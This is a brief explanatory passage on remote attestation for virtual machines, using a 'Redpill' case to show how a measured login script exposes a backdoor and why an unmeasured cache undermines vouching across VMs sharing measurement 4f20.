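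The Redpill case shows how attestation can help even when the approved code is unacceptable. The measurement covered the script that contained the login, so an outsider could find the login and connect it to the machines running at the time. On an ordinary server, customers would have had only the operator's word that nobody could log in.

An expert's findings about one VM apply to another with the same measurement only if they depend solely on what was measured. If two VMs report 4f20 but load different files from an unmeasured cache, an expert who has examined one of them can't vouch for the other.
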